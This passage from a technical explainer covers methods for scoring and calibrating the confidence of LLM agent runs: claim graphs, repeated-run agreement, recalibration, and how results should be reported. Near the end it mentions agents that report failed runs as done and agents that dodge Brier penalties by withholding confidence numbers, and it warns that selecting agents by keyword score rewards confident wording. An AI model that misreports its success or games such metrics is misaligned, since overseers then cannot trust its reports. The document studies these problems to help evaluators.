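2. The model searches the trajectory for evidence about each of the smallest claims. It labels each item as supporting the claim, undermining it or leaving it unverified, and cites the relevant steps.
3. In a separate call for each of these claims, a model states the probability that the claim is true. It sees the evidence and a shortened trajectory in which the cited steps stay intact.
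4. Multiply the probabilities to get the score for the run.

For a flight change, the smallest claims might be that the fare rules allow the change, that the booking now shows the new flight, and that the customer paid the right fee. If the tool accepted the request but the agent never looked up the booking, the second claim is unverified. If the claims have probabilities of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.90, the run scores $0.95 \times 0.70 \times 0.90 = 0.60$. Staff can see that the second claim lowered the score most and look up the booking.

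King and colleagues tested the method on 2,094 runs by agents based on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), EnterpriseOps-Gym (office workflows with many tools) and SkillsBench (long tasks that use prepared instructions). The table shows results with Qwen-3.8 27B as the scoring model. The ECE figures use bins with equal numbers of runs.

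| Benchmark and success rate | Method | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 73% | Ask for one number | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| | Token probabilities | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| | Claim graph | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym, 39% | Ask for one number | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| | Token probabilities | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| | Claim graph | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| SkillsBench, 49% | Ask for one number | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
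| | Token probabilities | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| | Claim graph | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.24 |

The token probabilities here are those that Qwen gave to the agent's last action, since the agents' own probabilities were not available.

The claim graph was much better calibrated than a single stated number, but it was no better overall at ranking the runs. It was worse at ranking software repairs, and also worse at ranking runs by Claude Code, where its AUROC was 0.54, compared with 0.64 for the single number.

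The claim graph's Brier scores are also close to those from giving every run the benchmark's success rate, which would have scored about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.25. Calculating that rate requires labelled runs, though, and the claim graph came close to the right average without any. That helps a developer with a new agent and no labels, but someone who already knows the success rate gains little.

Most of the improvement came from the last two steps. When the model built the graph but then stated one number for the whole run, the ECE on development data was 0.35. Scoring the claims separately and multiplying the scores reduced it to 0.10. King and colleagues credit the more focused judgments, but multiplication alone lowers the final score. Five claims at 0.9, for example, give 0.59. A lower score helps whenever the model is overconfident, even if it judges the separate claims poorly.

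The scoring cost $0.04 to $0.07 per run, a fraction of what the run cost. An alternative was to ask the scoring model ten times whether the run succeeded and use the share of "true" verdicts as the score. This did worse, with ECEs from 0.24 to 0.45.

### Why accurate steps don't add up to an accurate run

Multiplying probabilities is correct only if the errors are independent. The coin example in the first section showed the extreme cases, and ordinary agent errors can cause the same problem to a lesser degree.

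Suppose an airline agent has to decide whether a ticket can be changed and then calculate the fee. Over 100 runs, it gets each step right 80 times, and it reports a confidence of 0.8 each time. Both scores are perfectly calibrated, but the number of runs where it gets both steps right depends on how the errors overlap.

| How the errors fall | Runs with both steps right |
|---|---|
| Always in the same runs | 80 |
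| Independently | 64 |
| Never in the same run | 60 |

The product, 0.64, fits only the middle row. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates, and $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are 1 when the steps are right and 0 otherwise, then

$$P(\text{both right}) = p_1 p_2 + \text{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2)$$

The covariance is positive when the steps tend to succeed or fail together. It is 0.16 in the first row and −0.04 in the last. Step scores contain no information about the covariance, so making them more accurate doesn't help estimate it.

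For agents, the covariance is likely to be positive. If this agent misreads the fare rules, it may get both the decision and the fee wrong. Lin and colleagues note that each step builds on the agent's earlier output, and they found correlated step errors in recorded runs. The gap between the product of the step probabilities and the probability that the whole run is correct can also grow with the number of steps. If ten steps are each right 95% of the time, the product is 0.60, but if a single misreading makes all ten wrong together, 95% of runs are entirely correct.

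Claim graphs have the same problem. King and colleagues found that their claims didn't fully meet the independence assumption, yet multiplication gave better calibration than the other training-free rules they compared, including averages. This is possibly because two errors partly cancel, since the model's confidence in each claim is too high and multiplying confidences gives too low a result when claims are positively correlated. The balance could change with a different scoring model or with tasks that split into more claims. Holistic Trajectory Calibration avoids the problem because it learns from the outcome of the whole run.

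A score read during a run can also be miscalibrated at individual steps but look calibrated overall. Suppose runs scored 0.5 at step 5 succeed 80% of the time, and an equal number scored 0.5 at step 40 succeed 20% of the time. Pooled, they succeed half the time, so the score looks perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues found this kind of masking in real runs, where overconfidence appeared only late in the run. They propose measuring ECE separately at fixed checkpoints.

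### Agreement across repeated runs

If an agent reaches the same result every time it tries a task, the result is more likely to be right. Bouchard and Chauhan recorded one run per task with the model's randomness set to zero and three more with some randomness. They scored the first run by how well the other three agreed with it.

One measure of agreement between runs compares their sets of action types, which are the tools used and messages to the customer. If the first run used lookup, change and message, and a repeat used lookup, cancel and message, the runs share two of four types and the agreement is 0.5. Another measure uses a small language model to check whether the closing messages contradict each other. A third uses Gemini Flash-Lite to judge from both transcripts whether the runs reached the same outcome.

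Agreement on the outcome averaged an AUROC of 0.69 across all 20 combinations of model and task set, compared with 0.60 for closing messages. Two agents can both write "Your flight is changed" when only one has changed it. The published average for action-based measures is 0.71, but it is based on the best of four measures for each combination, chosen after the results were known.

The AUROC of outcome agreement varied widely. It was 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B on airline requests, where the agent succeeded 74% of the time, and 0.34 for gpt-4o-mini on telecom requests, where it succeeded 11% of the time. Two failed runs can agree because agents can repeat the same mistake. Across the customer-service tasks, the judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs where both runs succeeded, 22% where only one succeeded, and 40% where both failed.

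Those percentages allow a rough estimate of the success rate below which agreement stops indicating success. The estimate assumes that they hold for every agent and that each repeat succeeds at the agent's average rate. For an agent with a 74% success rate, a successful run agrees with 76% of its repeats and a failed run with 27%. For an agent with an 11% success rate, the figures are 30% and 38%, so agreement points towards failure. The change happens at a success rate of about 20%.

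The 40% figure is the least certain. Bouchard and Chauhan checked the judge against the final state of the database and found that 88% of the pairs it labeled equivalent were, but they had to leave out pairs in which both runs failed.

An agreement rate is also far from calibrated as a probability. The ECE for outcome agreement averages 0.23 across the published results, which is still better than the 0.31 for P(True).

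### Semantic entropy: grouping answers by meaning

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to measure how much a model's answers differ in meaning, and Farquhar and colleagues used it in 2024 to detect false answers. The model answers the same question several times. A second model groups the answers, usually by testing whether each of two answers implies the other, so "The fee is $35" and "You'll pay $35" go together. If $P_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, then

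$$\text{SE} = -\sum_k P_k \log P_k$$

This simple version of entropy counts the answers with each meaning, while others weight the answers by token probability. Higher entropy means more doubt. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If seven give a fee of $35 and three say the bag is free, it is 0.61 (using natural logarithms).

Semantic entropy describes the question, so all ten answers get the same value. Agreement differs between answers, since a "$35" answer matches six of the other nine and a "free" answer matches two. Agreement is therefore better for deciding which answer to keep.

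For an agent that changes things, grouping closing messages by meaning would miss differences in what the agent did. A better version would group whole runs by outcome, as the Gemini judge does for pairs. Bouchard and Chauhan didn't test semantic entropy.

### When a run can't be repeated

Three extra runs make the agent's work cost about four times as much. The judge adds only $0.002 per task. Fewer extra runs save money but give a weaker signal. With one extra run instead of three, the average AUROC for outcome agreement on the customer-service tasks fell from 0.68 to 0.63.

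Side effects are a bigger obstacle to repeating a run than cost. A benchmark gives every run a fresh copy of the database and a simulated customer who will make the same request again. After an agent changes a real flight, a second run would start from the changed booking and could charge the customer twice.

An airline could run the repeats on a copy of its booking system, if it has one that behaves like the original. It would still need to simulate the customer, and differences between the simulated conversations would count as disagreement.

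Another option is to repeat only the agent's choices. At each decision in gpt-4o-mini's recorded airline runs, Bouchard and Chauhan had the model choose its next action five more times without carrying it out. The rate at which it chose the same action was only a weak predictor of success, with an AUROC of at most 0.59. This estimate is imprecise because only 12 of the 50 runs succeeded. The method also can't show what would have happened after a different choice.

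### Comparing the methods

None of the three studies lists a count of hedging words or the agent's own success flag among its main baselines. The table collects results from separate experiments, including those in earlier sections. The "Labels" column covers only the labels needed to rank runs. Turning most of these scores into trustworthy probabilities also takes labelled runs.

| Method | Text | Token probabilities | Repeated runs | Labels | Extra cost per run | AUROC on agent runs |
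|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success flag | Status field or final message | No | No | No | Almost none | 0.62 for two AppWorld designs |
| Hedging words in the final message | Final message | No | No | No | Almost none | Not tested |
| Hedging words in the reasoning trace (*SELFDOUBT*) | Reasoning trace | No | No | Very few | Almost none, or one question if combined with a stated number | Not tested |
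| Stated number | Transcript or session | No | No | No | One question | 0.50–0.66 (King and colleagues) |
| Number of turns | No | No | No | No | Almost none | 0.66 on average |
| Token probabilities, best fixed rule | No | Yes | No | No | Almost none | 0.53 on average |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | No | Yes | No | Hundreds of runs | Almost none after training | 0.64–0.82, mostly question answering |
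| Confidence Reasoning Graphs | Whole transcript | No | No | No | $0.04–$0.07 | 0.54–0.68 |
| Agreement on the outcome | Whole transcripts | No | Yes | No | Three runs and $0.002 | 0.68 on average |
| Semantic entropy | Answers | Optional | Yes | No | Several answers or runs | Not tested |

Most of these AUROCs come from different agents and tasks, so small differences between rows mean little. But Bouchard and Chauhan used the same customer-service runs to test the number of turns, the fixed token-probability rule and agreement on the outcome, so those three can be compared directly. On average, counting turns did almost as well as checking agreement with three more runs. Bouchard and Chauhan didn't combine the two, so it is unclear how much agreement adds once the length of the run is known.

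## How should a heuristic score be calibrated, tested and reported?

A rule that subtracts 0.1 for each hedging word gives scores between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.9 doesn't automatically mean a 90% chance of success. To give the scores that meaning, a developer needs labelled runs. Recalibration adjusts the raw scores to match the success rates in those runs.

### From raw scores to success rates

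The simplest adjustment replaces each score with the success rate of the labelled runs that received it. Suppose the airline grades 200 runs, five on each of 40 tasks, and scores them with the 0.9 and 0.1 rule from earlier. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Raw score | Runs | Successes | Success rate | Logistic fit | Isotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 78 | 78% | 80% | 78% |
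| 0.8 | 40 | 26 | 65% | 72% | 73% |
| 0.7 | 20 | 18 | 90% | 62% | 73% |
| 0.3 | 30 | 6 | 20% | 22% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 16% | 10% |

The success rates correct the most serious error. A "done" without hedging is right 78% of the time instead of 90%, so staff should check those runs. But the same column shows a 90% success rate for messages with two hedging words, so only those would skip the check. That rate comes from only 20 runs and is probably due to chance.

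Logistic fitting, also called Platt scaling, is less sensitive to a few lucky runs because it draws one smooth curve through all the levels. In the form given by scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, the guide to a widely used Python library, the adjusted score for a raw score $s$ is

$$c = \frac{1}{1+\exp(As+B)}$$

The fitted $A$ and $B$ are the values that make the observed outcomes most likely. For the airline's runs, $A$ is about −4.33 and $B$ about 2.54, so a raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.80. However, the true relation may not follow such a curve.

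Isotonic fitting requires only that the adjusted score never falls as the raw score rises. It starts with the success rate at each raw score and works up from the lowest score, merging any level that has a lower success rate than the level below it and giving both their combined rate. Here the success rate drops from 90% at 0.7 to 65% at 0.8, so both levels get 73% (44 successes out of 60).

### What recalibration leaves unchanged

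A strictly increasing adjustment can't change which of two runs has the higher score. AUROC depends only on that order, so it stays the same. The airline's scores have an AUROC of 0.71 both before and after logistic recalibration. If a keyword proxy can't tell failed runs from successful ones, this kind of recalibration won't fix that.

The other two adjustments can change the AUROC. Isotonic fitting creates ties, according to scikit-learn, and here the tie between 0.7 and 0.8 raises the AUROC to 0.72. Using the separate success rates raises it to 0.76, because the 0.7 level then ranks highest. Neither gain means much, because both were measured on the same 200 runs used to set the values.

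A logistic fit can also reverse the ranking. If runs with higher raw scores fail more often, the fitted curve slopes downwards, and an AUROC of 0.41 becomes 0.59. A developer who sees this should find out why before using the score, since the reversal may not hold for the next batch of runs.

The score should be recalibrated on different runs from those used to build it, including any used to choose a keyword proxy's word list or penalty. Otherwise, according to scikit-learn's documentation, the adjusted probabilities end up too close to 0 and 1. The recalibrated score should then be tested on a third set of runs. All five attempts at a task should be in the same set, because testing the score on tasks already used to build or recalibrate it would inflate its measured performance.

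### How many labelled runs does it take?

A success rate from a few runs is uncertain. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate, based on the observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ runs:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For a 95% interval, $z = 1.96$.

| Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
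| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 360 of 400 | 87% to 93% |

With 18 successes in 20 runs, the airline can't tell whether the level is safe to accept unchecked or fails almost a third of the time. Even after 400 runs with the same success rate, it couldn't tell whether the true rate is above the 90% cutoff. Each score level needs its own runs, so a scale with more levels requires more runs.

The formula also assumes independent runs. If the 20 runs are five attempts at each of four tasks, and an agent usually either solves a task every time or never does, they give little more information than four independent runs. For the live experiments, Hathidara accounts for this by resampling whole tasks to compute intervals. For the recorded runs, Hathidara resamples single steps and acknowledges that the resulting intervals understate the uncertainty, because all the steps in a run share one outcome.

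scikit-learn suggests about 1,000 examples before isotonic fitting can be expected to match or beat the logistic kind. But Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, found that isotonic fitting often worked with as few as 50. They tested five open models on three sets of math questions, and the number of examples needed depended on how hard the questions were. The two figures are compatible if the raw scores are far too high. Fifty labels are enough to show that scores near 0.95 belong to answers that are right 60% of the time, and bringing them down removes most of the calibration error. Fifty labels are too few to measure the differences between five separate levels.

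The choice between methods may matter less than the number of labels. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), replacing logistic fitting with isotonic fitting or with success rates per bin changed the ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03. A developer with 200 runs and a five-level score could reasonably start with a logistic fit and compare it with the observed success rate at each level to see whether the curve is far off at any of them.

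### When the model, prompt or task changes

A recalibrated score describes the runs that supplied the labels. If the tasks get harder, the same message becomes weaker evidence of success. Suppose the airline's overall success rate falls from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, while successful runs and failed runs each keep the same mix of scores as before. Bayes' theorem then gives the new value $c'$ for a level that used to be worth $c$:

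$$\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

In the example, 64.5% of runs succeed, and a run reported with an unhedged "done" has a 78% chance of success. If only 40% of new requests succeed, that chance falls to 57%. This correction requires only the new overall success rate, rather than a new rate for every level.

A change of model can break the assumption behind this correction. In Advani's customer-service data, GPT-5.2 reported 13% of its failures as done and Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview reported 79%. If two such agents each succeed 60% of the time and report every success, "done" is correct 92% of the time for the first and 66% for the second. Because their success rates are the same, the formula would still give 92% after a switch from the first agent to the second. A new prompt that tells the agent to sound confident could break the same assumption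 for hedging words.

As noted earlier, Holistic Trajectory Calibration kept its ranking but lost its calibration when it moved from MMLU-Pro to Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows four more transfers from *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, again with the reduced feature set.

| Trained on → tested on | ECE, transferred | ECE, trained directly | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
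| SimpleQA → HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA → GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro → MATH500 | 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.792 | 0.816 |
| MMLU-Pro → StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |

Transfer worked well between some datasets, and two of these four fits had a lower ECE than the direct ones. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* attributes the good result on StrategyQA partly to its answers being short, like those of the multiple-choice MMLU-Pro. A lower success rate probably explains much of the poor result on GPQA, as it did on Humanity's Last Exam, since raw token scores were much more overconfident there than on SimpleQA.

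Applying a calibration from easy tasks to hard ones is riskier than the reverse. *SCOPE* (2026) sets a confidence threshold for language models that judge pairs of answers, aiming for at most 10% of accepted judgments to be wrong. When the threshold came from an easier benchmark, up to 20% of accepted judgments on harder ones were wrong. In the opposite direction, the error rate stayed between 3.5% and 6.7%, but the thresholds rejected more judgments than necessary. Ma and colleagues also found that a fit often transferred better in one direction than in the other.

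Using a calibrator outside the setting it was fitted for can be worse than not calibrating at all. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a calibrator based on token probabilities did worse than the raw probabilities when moved between math datasets. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) reports a similar failure. The study adapted a published calibrator and fitted it with 500 labelled answers to grade-school math questions. On harder math, the calibrator had a higher error than Qwen's unadjusted score.

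*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether a score transfers to a new agent. It uses 4,989 software-repair runs by ten models on the same 500 tasks. A program read each run as it progressed and stopped once its confidence in either success or failure reached 95%. Cao trained the program on some of the models and tested it on others.

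Calibration errors were similar for most unseen models. After a correction for differences in success rate, the typical gap between two models' errors was 2 percentage points for predicted successes and 4 for predicted failures. But confidence in success was about 14 points too high for gpt-5-mini, and confidence in failure was about 11 points too high for claude-opus-4.6. These two errors persisted when Cao changed the training models, the tasks and the stopping threshold. They didn't clearly recur on a second benchmark, so they may depend on the combination of model and task rather than on the model alone.

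An average over ten agents would have hidden both errors, so it's worth checking each new agent separately. This needn't take many labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) credits Li and Yang with showing that about 50 labelled examples from a new setting can restore most of the calibration, because rankings transfer better than confidence values. With 50 runs and a success rate near 60%, the standard error is 7 points, which is usually small enough to expose a 20-point error but too large to establish that a level is safe at 90%.

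The check also needs repeating when the agent stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues recommend testing agents again over time, because databases move and tools change their formats. For example, if a booking tool stops returning error messages, false successes could become more common.

### Missing and mixed scores

When an agent doesn't give a usable number, evaluators often fill in 0.5. This looks neutral, but it adds exactly 0.25 to the Brier total whether the run succeeds or fails. An agent that states 0.9 adds 0.81 if the run fails and 0.01 if it succeeds. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the average cost of stating 0.9 is

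$$0.01p + 0.81(1-p) = 0.81 - 0.8p$$

An agent that always states 0.9 confidence has an expected Brier score above 0.25 whenever its success rate $p$ is below 70%. At a 40% success rate, its score is 0.49. If it states no confidence, the evaluator's default of 0.5 improves the score to 0.25, although users now know less. A calibrated agent doesn't benefit from silence, because stating the true probability gives an average score of $p(1-p)$, which is never more than 0.25.

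Default values can also make a low AUROC hard to interpret. Hathidara used 0.5 when the confidence tag was missing or malformed, and in one test on the simulated web shop only 8% of the untrained model's tags were valid. If valid tags were equally common in successes and failures, about 85% of the success-failure pairs had the default on both sides and counted as ties. The AUROC then had to fall between 0.42 and 0.58, however good the valid numbers were. So the reported 0.50 is mostly evidence that the model didn't follow the format. Training raised the share of valid tags to 100%, so part of the later improvement in AUROC may come from having numbers to rank.

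Leaving out the silent runs creates a different problem, because an agent may fail to answer mainly when a run has gone badly. Replacing the missing numbers with inferred ones, as Rabanser and colleagues did, doesn't solve this, because the combined scores can look informative even when neither kind is informative on its own.

| Source of the score | Score given | Runs | Successes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
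| Stated by the agent | 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.50 |
| Inferred from wording | 0.60 | 50 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Both together | Mixed | 100 | 60 | 0.71 |

In this constructed example, each source gives all its runs the same score, so it can't rank them. Together the sources reach 0.71 because runs in which the agent answered the confidence question succeeded more often. The result therefore reflects only whether the agent answered, which an evaluator could record directly as a yes-or-no feature.

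The cleanest solution is to require the agent to state a numeric confidence. *FireWorldBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about fires, includes one in its answer format, so its Brier score covers every item. With old logs, an evaluator can treat "no number" as a separate score level and assign it the success rate of runs without a number in the labelled data. The evaluator should still report results for stated and inferred scores separately, along with how often each occurs.

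### Tests for a keyword proxy

A keyword proxy should first beat a constant score equal to the average success rate. It should then beat the success flag alone, because the flag is simpler and doesn't depend on anyone's word list. The comparison is fair only if all the scores had access to the same labelled runs. For the airline's 200 runs, the results are:

| Score | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
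| Average success rate for every run | 0.229 | 0.50 |
| Raw score with the hedging penalty | 0.187 | 0.71 |
| Logistic fit of that score | 0.178 | 0.71 |
| Isotonic fit of that score | 0.173 | 0.72 |
| Success rate for each flag value, ignoring hedging | 0.174 | 0.71 |

The raw score easily beats predicting the average success rate for every run, but almost all of that advantage comes from the success flag. Runs succeed 76% of the time when the agent reports success and 17.5% of the time when it reports failure. Using those two rates as the predictions gives a better Brier score than the logistic fit with the hedging penalty. The isotonic fit does better by 0.001 on the runs it was fitted to, but that advantage could easily disappear on new runs. A developer with these results should leave hedging words out of the score unless they clearly improve it on unseen runs.

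Run length also belongs in the comparison, because it predicts failure about as well as some much more elaborate methods. Resampling whole tasks gives an interval for each difference in Brier score. If a proxy beats the success flag by 0.01 with an interval from −0.02 to 0.04, it hasn't been shown to be better, because the interval includes zero.

The proxy score should also stay the same when someone rewrites the closing messages without changing the work. For example, "I'm not sure your flight was changed, because the booking tool returned an error" could be rewritten more directly as "The booking tool returned an error, and I have no confirmation that your flight was changed." Both give the customer the same warning. But if the list of hedging phrases contains "not sure", an agent that sets its status to "done" gets 0.8 for the first message and 0.9 for the second.

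A rewording test can use labelled runs that played no part in building the score:

1. Have a language model write a more assertive and a more cautious version of each closing message. Both must keep every fact and every claim about whether the task is finished.
2. Have a person check a sample, since a rewrite that turns "submitted" into "completed" has changed the content.
3. Choose one version of each message at random and score it with the original word list and fit.
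4. Compare the Brier score and AUROC with those for the original messages.

The random choice matters because adding exactly one hedge to every message would lower all the scores together and hardly change the ranking. Mixing the styles shows what happens when agents with different habits share one scoring rule.

A score that fails this test depends on the agent's style of wording, so a new prompt or model could make it uninformative. The original hedges may still have been informative, because an agent's "not sure" may reflect real doubt that the rewrite hides. A useful companion test keeps the tone the same and replaces a confirmation with an error, which should lower the score.

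### What happens when the score picks the winner

A developer who tries ten agents and keeps the one with the highest average keyword score will favor agents that write more confidently as well as agents that succeed more often. If differences in style affect the score more than differences in success rate, style will mostly determine which agent the developer keeps.

For a rough calculation, let the agents' true success rates vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and let style shift their average scores independently with a standard deviation of 10 points. If both follow a normal distribution, the share of a high score that reflects real success is

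$$\frac{5^2}{5^2+10^2} = 0.2$$

If the developer chose the best-scoring of ten agents, its dashboard score would be about 17 points above average, but its success rate at completing bookings would be only about 3.4 points above average. Choosing by the true success rate would have gained about 7.7 points.

Repeated selection makes this worse because it can create confident wording as well as choose it. If a developer keeps revising the prompt to raise the score, adding "Answer directly and don't hedge" will look like an improvement even if it has no effect on the bookings. Rewarding a model for high scores during training would also push it towards confident wording. Brier scores can be gamed too if missing numbers count as 0.5, because an overconfident agent can improve its result by not giving a number. Rabanser and colleagues warn more generally that optimizing reliability metrics without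 fixing the underlying failures could create a false sense of security.

The old recalibration can't be trusted after developers select agents by keyword score. It was fitted to labelled runs from agents whose hedges nobody had tried to remove, and a missing hedge may mean much less once the prompt forbids hedging. Developers should choose agents by outcome labels and use the keyword score only to decide which runs to check. If they do select by score, they need new labelled runs from the chosen agent before they rely on its inferred confidence.

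### What to report

The Brier score is a sensible headline metric. Princeton University uses it as one, with ECE and AUROC as diagnostics. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) also puts the Brier score ahead of ECE, so that a constant score can't look strong just by matching the average success rate.

The Brier score depends partly on how often the agent succeeds, so a report should also give the Brier score of a constant prediction equal to the success rate. That constant scores 0.05 for an agent that succeeds 95% of the time and 0.24 for one that succeeds 60% of the time.

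| Item | What the airline would state |
|---|---|
| Source of each score | Whether it comes from a stated number, the status field, the wording or a mixture, with separate results for each |
| Missing scores | The share of runs without a score, their success rate and the value used for them |
| Word list | Every word and penalty, the matching and negation rules, and whether the program searched the final message or the reasoning trace |
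| Outcome label | Who or what graded the runs, and whether a partly completed request counts as a failure |
| Recalibration | The method, the number of labelled runs and tasks, and the model, prompt and dates they came from |
| Results | Brier score, ECE and AUROC on unseen tasks, with intervals and the same figures for the average success rate and the flag alone |

The results should have a separate row for each agent and each kind of task, because a score that only separates hard tasks from easy ones can look good when all runs are combined. Each row should also give the number of runs and tasks, because 90% from 20 runs is much less reliable than 90% from 400.
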